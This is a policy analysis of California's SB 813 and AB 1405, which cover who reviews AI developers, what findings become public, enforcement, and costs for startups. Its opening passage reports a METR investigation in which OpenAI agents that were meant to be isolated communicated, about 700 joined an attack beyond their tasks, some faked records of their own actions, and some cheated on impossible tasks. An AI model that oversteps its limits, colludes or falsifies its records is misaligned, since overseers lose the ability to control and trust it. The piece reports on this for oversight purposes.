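OpenAI also set the dates that METR could investigate and agreed to seven questions. These left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to fix the problem and a later attack by agents on its infrastructure. METR could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for data, and OpenAI was fairly generous in providing it. METR started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI chose to invite it back and supply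 a much larger set, which METR estimated to cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

Despite the free credits and limited access, METR published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully faked parts of the record of their own actions. METR also concluded that impossible tasks in the test had encouraged the agents to cheat.

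They may have softened it, though. METR acknowledged in a footnote that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stood by its main conclusions. METR had refused a fee, so a ban on payment would not have removed this pressure.

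Reviewers could be given more generous terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be allowed to run the models involved and analyze their training data. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and suggested legally requiring companies to accept investigations after sufficiently serious incidents.

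Under SB 813, an IVO could probably accept terms much like METR's. It would be charging no fee, and OpenAI's right to redact the report limited what METR could publish, not what it could conclude. The use of GPT-5.6 Sol is more doubtful, because GovOps might decide that relying on a developer's model counts as operational dependence. IVOs would then need other tools. A developer may not want its confidential transcripts sent to a competitor's model, so the IVO might have to run an openly available model on its own computers and pay for the computing.

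## What would the public and the state get to see?

METR could publish what it found at OpenAI because its agreement with the company allowed it to. In California, an IVO will also need its contract to allow publication, and neither it nor the developer will have a duty to publish anything about the model. The two laws make a fair amount of information about the reviewers public, such as how GovOps chooses IVOs and which auditors have registered. But they don't require anyone to show the public, or even the state, what a reviewer concluded about a particular AI system.

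### Where each document goes

The final texts of SB 813, on GovBuddy, and AB 1405, on CalMatters, send the main documents to the following places.

| Document | Who receives it | When | Duty to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and criteria for IVOs | Everyone, on GovOps's website | By January 1, 2028 | Yes |
| An IVO's application | GovOps | When the organization applies | No |
| An IVO's assessment of a model | Whoever the contract names, normally the developer | Whenever the contract provides | No |
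| An IVO's annual report | GovOps and the Legislature | Yearly, starting at least 12 months after designation | No |
| Report of a covered AI audit | The auditee | After the audit, with no set deadline | No |
| Registry entry | Everyone, on GovOps's website | From January 1, 2029, with updates within 90 days of a material change | Yes, apart from trade secrets in the operating procedure |
| Misconduct report about a registered auditor | GovOps, and other state agencies where enforcement requires it | Whenever someone submits one, once the registry opens | No |

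If an IVO concludes that an unreleased model could talk an amateur through making a nerve agent, SB 813 does not require the IVO to tell GovOps. Similarly, if a registered auditor finds that a company is ignoring its own safety procedures, the auditor gives its report to the company under AB 1405, which names no other recipient.

The state may be able to get an audit report later. If someone accuses a registered auditor of breaking AB 1405, GovOps may obtain the information it reasonably needs to decide whether the accusation is true, which could include the report and the evidence behind it. But the accusation has to be about the auditor, so a concern that the auditee's AI system is dangerous would not be enough.

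SB 813 gives GovOps no matching power over IVOs, but it directs the agency to consider material misrepresentations in an IVO's audit reports when writing its procedures for suspending IVOs. GovOps could hardly do this without reading some reports, so it may make access to them a condition of designation.

Lawsuits could also reveal audit findings, but only after someone claims to have been harmed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) noted that audits leave a paper trail, which helps show whether a company took reasonable care. A developer that cites an audit in its defense should expect the other side to ask for the report.

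IVO applications will contain information that the public could use, including the tests an applicant plans to run. GovOps does not have to post the applications. Someone could request one under California's Public Records Act, which covers documents held by state agencies, but the law has exemptions, and an applicant would probably argue that its methods are trade secrets. Keeping some tests private also makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass them.

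Registered auditors will have to reveal more about their methods, because GovOps must post what they submit, including each auditor's standard operating procedure. An earlier draft required the procedure to have enough detail for a third party to judge whether the auditor followed recognized industry standards, and it required the auditor to document any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Under the enacted law, the auditor only has to name the standards it applies and describe the basis for such claims. It may also cut trade secrets from the procedure without explaining the cuts.

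GovOps must keep each misconduct report for as long as the auditor remains registered and for ten years afterward, but it does not have to publish any of them. An auditor with twenty reports against it could therefore look the same in the registry as an auditor with none.

### What an IVO's annual report leaves out

SB 813 requires each IVO to send GovOps and the Legislature a yearly report containing:

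- summaries of its standards and methods;
- changes to its governance policies or sources of funding that bear on its independence or conflicts of interest;
- changes to the information in its application.

None of these items covers findings about particular models. An IVO could comply without naming any model it had assessed, or saying how many it had assessed and how many did badly. Legislators could not learn from the report whether models were becoming more dangerous, or whether the IVO ever gave a client an unfavorable assessment.

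The part about funding covers only changes. An IVO that gets a third of its income from one developer when it applies, and still does a year later, has no funding change to report. A reader could learn of the original dependence only from the application, if the application mentioned it at all. If the developer's share grew to two thirds, the IVO could argue that its sources of funding had not changed.

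SB 813 sets an earliest date for the first report but no deadline. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so an IVO designated that day could not owe a report before January 1, 2028. In practice, the first report would come later, because GovOps must first hold its working groups and write its criteria. If GovOps finishes on its deadline of January 1, 2028, and designates an IVO the same day, the first report can arrive on January 1, 2029.

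IVOs may redact these reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In any published version, an IVO must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. For instance, an IVO that tests models on an unpatched flaw in a brand of factory equipment could remove the brand's name and explain that it did so for cybersecurity reasons.

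The IVO must also keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 813 does not specify who may inspect it during that time, and it does not appoint anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary. An IVO may redact the documents it provides to meet its reporting duty, which are the copies for GovOps and the Legislature, so the state itself could receive a report with passages missing.

The redaction rule is detailed, but it protects fairly harmless material because the annual report is about the IVO. The rule does not apply to assessments of models, which will contain the most sensitive information. If a contract lets the developer cut passages from an assessment before publication, SB 813 does not require anyone to mark the cuts.

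### Whether auditors must keep their clients' secrets

AB 1405 as enacted imposes no duty on auditors to keep an auditee's information confidential. The 2025 version did. Besides allowing disclosure with the auditee's written permission, under a subpoena or in answer to a regulator's official inquiry, it would have let an auditor disclose confidential information:

- to defend itself in a legal case brought by the auditee;
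- to consult another enrolled auditor;
- to organizations that review auditors' professional standards;
- to a possible buyer or merger partner, under a nondisclosure agreement;
- where state or federal law specifically permitted it.

Lawmakers deleted the rule and its exceptions and removed the rule from the bill's official summary. Section 11549.85, which used to contain the rule, now lets GovOps adopt regulations.

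The deletion does not open audits to the public. A developer can ask for a confidentiality clause in its contract, and most developers probably will. The clause could be stricter than the deleted rule in the 2025 version, which would have let an auditor answer a regulator's official inquiry without the auditee's permission. For example, a contract might require the auditor to stay silent until it receives a subpoena. GovOps could try to prevent this by using its authority to adopt further standards of professional conduct.

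Accountants may follow their professional rules instead of AB 1405's, and those rules restrict disclosure of confidential client information. An accounting firm and a cybersecurity firm could therefore do the same audit under different duties.

The law thus requires secrecy mostly through accountants' professional rules and general laws such as those on trade secrets. The two statutes permit some further secrecy by allowing redactions and letting GovOps keep applications and misconduct reports off its website. They let the contract between developer and reviewer determine whether the reviewer's conclusions about an AI system become public. Critics who predict that findings will stay private are therefore predicting what developers will ask for and reviewers will accept.

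### Three assessments, one published

A developer that controls publication can mislead the public without saying anything false, by publishing only the favorable results. Suppose it hires three IVOs to judge whether its new model is dangerously good at cyberattacks, and two rate the risk as high and one as low. The developer could post only the low rating on its website and add that California designated the IVO that gave it.

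Some assumed numbers show how misleading this could be. Say an IVO gives a low rating to 90% of safe models and to 30% of dangerous ones, and a customer starts out thinking this model is equally likely to be either. The customer's confidence that the model is safe should then depend heavily on what the developer did behind the scenes:

| What the customer knows | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
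| The developer bought one assessment, would have published it either way, and got a low rating | 75% |
| The developer bought three assessments and published a low rating, as it would have done if it got at least one | 60% |
| All three ratings: two high, one low | 6% |

The second figure is much lower than the first because a dangerous model has three chances to receive a low rating. The probability that at least one of three IVOs gives it a low rating is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, compared with 99.9% for a safe model, so the published rating does little to distinguish the two. These figures assume that the IVOs err independently. If they all used similar tests, they would tend to agree, and buying several assessments would help the developer less.

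A customer would not know how many assessments the developer had bought, and the Legislature could not find out from the annual reports. An IVO that gained the developer as a major new client might have to report the source of funding, but not the rating it gave. The two IVOs that gave high ratings might notice the developer's announcement and object, but a confidentiality clause could prevent them from doing so publicly.

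A developer can also publish only part of an audit report. AB 1405 requires the report to state material gaps in the evidence, but the developer may post the conclusion and leave out the statement of those gaps.

This also hurts honest developers. A startup that bought a single assessment and got a good result cannot easily prove that it did not buy two more. A public list of assessments would help if IVOs added each one before testing began. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance partly for this reason. The list would not have to reveal any findings. GovOps could arguably require such a list, because the criteria in SB 813 are only the minimum it must consider. Publishing a summary of each audit, as an Illinois law will require of large developers, would go further.

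### Reasons for keeping findings confidential

A detailed report about a dangerous model can itself be dangerous, because it might contain the exact requests that got past the model's safeguards or an unfixed weakness in the developer's security. Each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal it, and reviewers are already targets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody got anything sensitive in either case. GovOps would also become an attractive target if it held every IVO's findings.

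Developers also have commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the things the company cannot share publicly. The company's alternative is to give outside evaluators extensive access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. In October it announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

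Confidentiality may encourage candor too. An engineer who thinks a safety test was rushed will probably speak more freely to a reviewer if her words won't be published. And a developer that fears bad publicity may decide not to commission a review, so a duty to publish every finding might leave the public with fewer findings. This is a serious problem in California, where nearly all reviews under the framework will be voluntary.

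These arguments apply much better to some information than to the rest. Publishing an instruction that defeats a model's safeguards could help a criminal, while disclosing that an IVO rated the model's risk as high would mostly embarrass the developer.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators, too, should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their conclusions. She reasons that there are no settled methods for measuring whether people could lose control of advanced AI, so a reviewer's conclusion depends heavily on judgment. Outside scientists may have to trust that a reviewer is not lying, but she wants them to be able to read the evidence and reach their own view. They could then tell which reviewers are competent, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

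If she is right, publication would make lenient reviewers less of a problem even if developers kept choosing and paying them. In 2024, the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly advised that auditors who cannot yet rely on agreed standards should show their work so that others can evaluate it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this advice when it considered AB 1405.

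Cotra also wants AI companies to learn from the details of one another's safety work, which she thinks they now describe too vaguely for competitors to copy. This conflicts with the case for trade secrets, because a description of how a company trained its model to behave safely might also show a rival how to train a more capable one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR itself did not release the prompts or code it used in its OpenAI investigation.

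### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 shows what a reviewer can achieve when the developer may redact its report. METR wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, as it had at OpenAI.

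METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

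METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

Outsiders can follow only part of the reasoning. One published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and one that included other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone with only this evidence could reasonably believe that the speed-up was much smaller than METR thought.

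*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts, who will not get to see it, might have interpreted it differently.

The main conclusion still reached a wide audience. AP (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also published a criticism of Anthropic's August risk report, one that nobody could have made from public documents alone. According to the report's public version, AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

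METR had read a private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from that version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader could easily have taken the sentence to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

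METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. The review also found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold that the company had set for itself. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly 2 than as below 2. An IVO could have read the same private report and spotted the same difference, but under a strict confidentiality clause it could have told only Anthropic.

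Other METR reviews show that much depends on the terms and on how the developer uses them, and that a developer's right to redact does not always lead to a flattering review. In May, METR (2026) published its view that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review altogether. Anthropic did not redact anything, and after its comments they changed some wording and improved a method but did not change any conclusions.

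Redactions also matter more in some reviews than in others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it received five passages missing from the public version. A reviewer with both versions can at least judge whether the missing text would change a reader's mind.

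All of these reviews were published, however, so they are poor evidence of how often developers suppress reviews. If a company had used a veto like the one Anthropic held in October, the public might never have heard of the review. METR also had an unusually strong bargaining position because it does not charge developers and can afford to turn down a review. To win the contract, an IVO that needs the fee might give up the right to publish. GovOps could make this less likely by requiring every IVO to keep the right METR had to disclose that redactions took place and whether its conclusions depended on them.

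Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full version. Elected officials could then examine the evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it. SB 813 has no similar provision for California, where the Legislature will receive summaries of an IVO's methods but no assessment of any model, redacted or complete.

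## What happens if a reviewer breaks the rules?

If a reviewer breaks the independence rules, GovOps will be able to withdraw an IVO's designation or remove an auditor from the registry. But neither law provides for fines or routine inspections. Without inspections, the agency will mostly have to rely on complaints, and a developer that benefits from a lenient review has no reason to complain.

### Losing IVO status

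Under the final text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, GovOps's procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation must take six things into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- failure to keep adequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
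- lapses in cybersecurity.

The list covers most serious misconduct. For example, an IVO that dropped a test because the developer disliked it, and then left this out of its report, would probably have both departed from appropriate standards and misrepresented its work. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July had only five grounds, and lawmakers added the sixth, cybersecurity, later.

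None of the six automatically leads to a penalty. GovOps will decide how serious a breach has to be, how long a suspension lasts and whether the IVO gets a hearing. SB 813 doesn't specify whether GovOps must adopt these procedures under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment. The California Chamber of Commerce raised the same question about the standards in the July draft. If GovOps skips public notice and comment, an IVO facing suspension might challenge the procedures in court.

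An IVO that loses its designation may still assess AI models, so the penalty would hurt it only if customers, insurers or courts cared about the designation and knew that the IVO had lost it. GovOps has no duty to announce a suspension. The IVO also does not have to withdraw its earlier assessments, so a developer could keep a favorable one on its website.

### Removal from the auditor registry

AB 1405 sets out more of the process. Suppose the lead auditor on a covered AI audit starts negotiating for a job with the developer halfway through, which the law forbids, and a colleague reports it on GovOps's website. Under the enacted text on CalMatters, GovOps may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs, such as the auditor's emails. If it finds a violation, it has grounds to remove the audit firm from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement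 authority.

Before removing the firm, GovOps must explain its reasons in writing and give the firm a reasonable opportunity to contest them or fix the violation. The firm might stay on the registry by taking the lead auditor off the job and having someone else redo the work.

Removal is a heavier penalty than losing IVO status, because from 2029 a removed firm is barred from selling any covered AI audits. But AB 1405 doesn't set a waiting period before the firm can register again or stop the same people from registering a new company. GovOps may be able to address both problems through regulations.

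The Attorney General's role is less clear. AB 1405 sets no fines, so the Attorney General would have to seek penalties under another law, perhaps California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

GovOps may find it harder to act against people who never register than against those who do. AB 1405 prohibits unregistered people from selling covered AI audits, but GovOps's express power to investigate applies only to registered auditors, and an unregistered seller has no registration to lose. Customers can partly protect themselves by checking for a registration number, which auditors must display in advertisements for covered AI audits.

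The final law also omits the 2025 version's ban on auditors knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. A deliberately false report would still breach the duty to report findings objectively and impartially, but an explicit ban would have been simpler to enforce.

### The separate route for accountants

Licensed accountants answer mainly to the California Board of Accountancy. If GovOps determines that an accountant or accounting firm in good standing has violated AB 1405, it must notify the accountant and the board in writing. The board must then investigate under its existing procedures and tell GovOps what it found and what action it took.

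It is unclear how GovOps would make that determination. AB 1405 lets GovOps investigate registered auditors "except as provided by" the subdivision on accountants, which could mean that only the board may investigate accountants. But the board's duty to investigate begins only after GovOps has found a violation, so under that reading GovOps would have to reach its finding from the complaint alone.

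GovOps would also have to apply standards it didn't write. AB 1405 lets accountants follow their profession's independence rules instead of its own, so the agency could find that an accountant lacked independence only by deciding that they had broken the profession's rules.

Accountants may have more to lose than other auditors. The board can revoke an accountant's license, which would end their ordinary audit work too. A cybersecurity firm removed from the registry could still do everything except covered AI audits. But the board's expertise is in accounting, so it may struggle to judge whether an accountant tested a developer's AI controls properly.

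In August 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee quoted the board's warning about "overlapping regulatory responsibilities" and the extra cost of coordinating them under an earlier version of AB 1405. The separate route preserves the board's authority over accountants but still requires two agencies to handle one case.

### Who would report a breach

Any individual will be able to report a registered auditor through GovOps's website, but few people will know enough to do so. The public and rival auditors will usually not see the audit report. The developer will see it, but is much more likely to complain about an auditor that was too strict than about one that was too lenient. If GovOps relied on complaints alone, it might investigate strict auditors more often than lenient ones.

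The auditor's own employees are the most promising source, and AB 1405 protects them. A registered auditor may not stop an employee from giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or from submitting a misconduct report to GovOps. This applies to employment contracts too, so an auditor could not enforce a confidentiality clause against an employee who reported the auditor through one of these channels. The auditor also may not retaliate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information indicates a breach of AB 1405, but doesn't have to be right.

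The protection has limits:

- It doesn't cover telling a journalist or posting the information online.
- It covers breaches by the auditor. An employee who thinks that the auditor followed every rule but that the developer's AI system is dangerous would need protection from another law.
- It refers to employees, so contractors like the one on METR's OpenAI team may fall outside it.

SB 813 has no whistleblower clause and doesn't create a way to report an IVO. An IVO's employee could use the AB 1405 website if the IVO was also a registered auditor, but AB 1405 would protect only reports of suspected breaches of that law. If the IVO had broken GovOps's designation criteria, the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. A breach of the criteria might not count as one.

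GovOps might also learn of a conflict of interest from an IVO's application and annual reports, but not of a bad test result that the IVO ignored.

### No routine inspections

Neither law requires GovOps to inspect reviewers regularly or repeat any of their work, so California has no equivalent of the surprise repeat readings in Gujarat. If nobody reports an auditor, it could go for years without GovOps looking at any of its audits.

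GovOps could probably add inspections for IVOs, for example by designating only organizations that agree to open their files each year and let another team rerun some of their tests. Adding inspections for registered auditors would be harder. AB 1405 lets GovOps adopt regulations reasonably necessary for the law's purposes, but it ties the power to investigate to "receiving a report alleging a violation." An auditor could argue that lawmakers chose a complaint system and that GovOps may not turn it into an inspection system.

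Some opponents of the laws also wanted stronger safeguards. BSA, the software trade association, objected that SB 813 lacked adequate safeguards for the competence and credibility of IVOs, according to a Senate floor analysis on CalMatters. In opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups wrote that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct. These groups mostly wanted California to wait or rely on other tools, but their complaint about oversight resembles that of critics who think the laws are too weak.

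### The inspector that Congress created after Enron

Supporters often compare AI auditors to financial ones. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will "act like financial accounting firms." But financial auditing in the United States has had a public inspector for more than two decades.

Before then, the large accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

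Companies still choose and pay their auditors under this system. But PCAOB inspectors select some of each firm's audits and review the auditor's working papers. They must inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. The PCAOB can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. It gets most of its money from fees on public companies.

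PCAOB staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That rate can't be applied to all audits, partly because inspectors often pick riskier ones, and it doesn't mean the companies' accounts were wrong. But investors reading the auditors' opinions would have had little chance of spotting these failures.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, because some foreign governments refused to let inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Governments did not decide at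 random whether to admit inspectors, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the result.

Inspection may also drive weak auditors out of the market. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors, each with fewer than 100 public clients, left the market after the 2002 law. Those that left tended to be lower quality than those that stayed, judging partly by their inspection and peer review reports. Their former clients were then more likely to receive a warning from the new auditor that the company might not survive. The 2002 law changed much else at the same time, so inspections may not be the only cause.

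Both studies suggest that a state can improve audits while still letting clients choose their auditors. The effect might be smaller in AI. A PCAOB inspector can compare an auditor's files with detailed auditing standards, while a GovOps inspector would have few agreed standards for judging whether an IVO had tested a model well enough. If hundreds of small AI auditors left the market, as small accounting firms did, developers would also have fewer reviewers to choose from.

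### Money and staff

Even a complaint system needs staff. GovOps estimated in 2025 that AB 1405 would cost it between $5 million and $10 million a year. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the money would pay for the website, staff, data management, complaints and coordination with enforcement agencies.

The estimate was for the July 2025 version, which covered only audits required by state statute and didn't give GovOps its current power to investigate. The committee approved the bill on August 13, 2026, and lawmakers rewrote it on August 25. Floor analyses from that week repeat the 2025 figure, which probably leaves out the cost of the new investigations.

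Registration fees could pay for some or all of this, since AB 1405 caps them at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover everything, the amount for each auditor would depend heavily on how many registered:

| Registered auditors | Annual fee if the scheme costs $5 million | Annual fee if it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
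| 500 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

GovOps will need some money from the state's general budget at first, because it has to build the registry before it can collect any fees, and it can't spend the fees until the Legislature appropriates them. It will probably need more after that unless many auditors register, because a small audit firm could hardly pay $200,000 a year.

The Assembly's floor analysis of the August 26 version of SB 813 listed the cost of overseeing IVOs as "Unknown." An earlier estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year was for the standards commission that lawmakers dropped. They also dropped a provision letting the state charge IVOs fees to cover its costs, so the enacted law gives GovOps no income from the IVOs it oversees.

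Checking a reviewer's work on advanced AI could be expensive. If each check used as much computing as METR's inquiry at OpenAI, $5 million would pay for about twelve of them, with nothing left for staff or the registry. Most complaints would need far less computing, since an investigator doesn't have to run an AI model to find out whether an auditor negotiated for a job. For comparison, the PCAOB's 2024 budget was about $385 million, although it oversees a much larger industry.

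The governor's next budget proposal, due by January 10, 2027, may give an early indication of how many people the agency will have for the work.

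## Would the framework favor established developers?

As enacted, the framework gives established AI developers a modest advantage at most, because a startup that can't afford a review doesn't have to get one. The advantage would grow if customers, insurers or courts came to expect reviews. Large developers would then spend a smaller share of their revenue on reviews than startups would, already know the evaluators, and have engineers to spare while GovOps writes its criteria. But a good assessment could help an unknown company more than a famous one, so some effects may favor startups.

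### The cost of a review

Under the enacted text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, an IVO may charge a developer reasonable market rates. The law doesn't cap fees, require discounts for small companies or provide public money for reviews. Some of the IVO's work, such as negotiating a contract, learning how the system works and preparing tests, takes about as long for a small developer as for a large one. The developer's staff also have to gather records and answer questions.

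The worry about cost is based on the $400,000 in computing that METR used at OpenAI. If a review cost that much, a startup with $5 million in annual revenue would spend 8% of its revenue on it, while a developer with $500 million would spend 0.08%. The startup might have to do without two engineers to pay for the review.

But $400,000 is the token cost of one investigation, not a price that any IVO has quoted. A routine review of a small company's product could be far cheaper, because METR had to study about 1,200 AI agents, many of which had attacked another company. A review could also cost more, since METR charged nothing for its staff's time. Stan quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who thought the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time," and more human time would have raised the bill. The work also took six days instead of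 the planned two, and a startup would struggle to pay for that overrun.

Even a much cheaper review would weigh more heavily on the startup. Suppose the large developer pays $400,000 and the startup pays less:

| Price of the startup's review | Share of its $5 million revenue | Compared with the large developer's 0.08% |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 8% | 100 times as much |
| $40,000 | 0.8% | 10 times as much |
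| $4,000 | 0.08% | The same |

An IVO could hardly do a serious assessment for $4,000, so small developers that get reviewed will almost certainly spend a larger share of their revenue on the assessment than large developers will.

Financial auditing in the United States suggests how large the gap could be. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, requires public companies to assess their financial controls and requires the larger ones to have an outside auditor check that assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, compared audit fees in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006). In 2004, companies with a market value of more than $1 billion paid a median of $0.13 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue. Companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14, about nine times as much relative to revenue. These figures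 cover all audit fees, so the law caused only part of the difference. They also suggest that the 100-to-1 ratio in the AI example is too pessimistic, because auditors charge larger clients more.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, isolated the effect of this financial-controls rule by comparing companies just above and just below its size threshold. The rule raised audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies, although it also made their reported earnings more cautious. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the outside check of their controls. However, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found signs that some companies had held back investment and paid out more cash to stay below the threshold.

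Those companies could avoid the rule only by staying small or leaving the stock market. A California startup can decline a review, which is the best reply to the argument about cost.

SB 813's provision on duplicate work may not let a startup reuse an audit it has already bought for a customer or another state. The provision tells GovOps to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. But it covers only the requirements of section 8898.1, which in the final law concern IVOs, not developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that when lawmakers added the provision in July, the same section also dealt with state standards for AI systems. A developer could then have used an existing report to show that its system met those standards. Lawmakers later deleted the standards and kept the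 provision, so it may now help only organizations applying to become IVOs, which might pass some of the savings on to their clients.

GovOps could find out how unequal the costs are by asking IVOs what they charge clients of different sizes and asking those clients how many hours their own staff spent on verification. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to report either number.

### Established ties to evaluators

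OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have taken part in METR's reviews. Their lawyers have negotiated terms of access, their engineers know what evaluators ask for, and evaluators have designed many tests with these companies' models in mind. A startup seeking its first review would have to learn the process from scratch.

SB 813 allows such ties to continue, since having assessed a developer before doesn't count against an IVO. This is sensible in some ways. An evaluator that has studied three of a developer's models will probably spot a problem in the fourth more quickly, so familiarity can hurt a large developer as well as help it.

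The ties would matter more if there were few IVOs. In 2025, Fathom told a Senate committee that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to become certifiers under that year's version of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO," the bill's term at the time for a private certifier. Three advocacy groups, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, doubted that anyone in the country except perhaps Fathom could meet the criteria. That version would still have required the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier.

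Fathom, the bill's sponsor, therefore stood to gain from it. But it would gain as a reviewer, and a reviewer doesn't necessarily want the same things as OpenAI or Anthropic. A reviewer would want as many developers as possible to buy reviews, including startups. It might also want few competitors, which would keep prices high and hurt startups most. The final law doesn't guarantee Fathom a role. GovOps doesn't have to designate anyone, and any organization that meets its criteria may apply.

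If only three or four IVOs open, they will probably have waiting lists. An IVO might give priority to a large developer for the repeat business of several model releases a year, while a startup with one product could wait six months and miss its launch. More IVOs would reduce this problem, especially if some specialized in small companies. The 2025 version expressly let certifiers tailor their plans to one segment of the AI market. The final law doesn't mention this, but it doesn't prevent an IVO from specializing in, say, medical software.

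The number of IVOs and the review wait times for large and small clients would show whether existing ties matter. GovOps will know how many IVOs there are, but to learn the wait times, it would have to ask for more than SB 813 requires in the annual reports.

### Influence over the criteria

Large companies can more easily spare engineers for the working groups that will advise GovOps on its criteria, so critics could reasonably worry that incumbents will write rules that suit themselves.

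In 2025, industry groups objected that the framework could give industry too little influence. TechNet, a technology trade association, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that industry perspectives might be "underrepresented" and that an overly academic approach would overlook how companies test their products internally. The California Chamber of Commerce also objected to excluding industry from the planned certifiers. The final law guarantees industry engineers a place in the working groups, but not in the IVOs.

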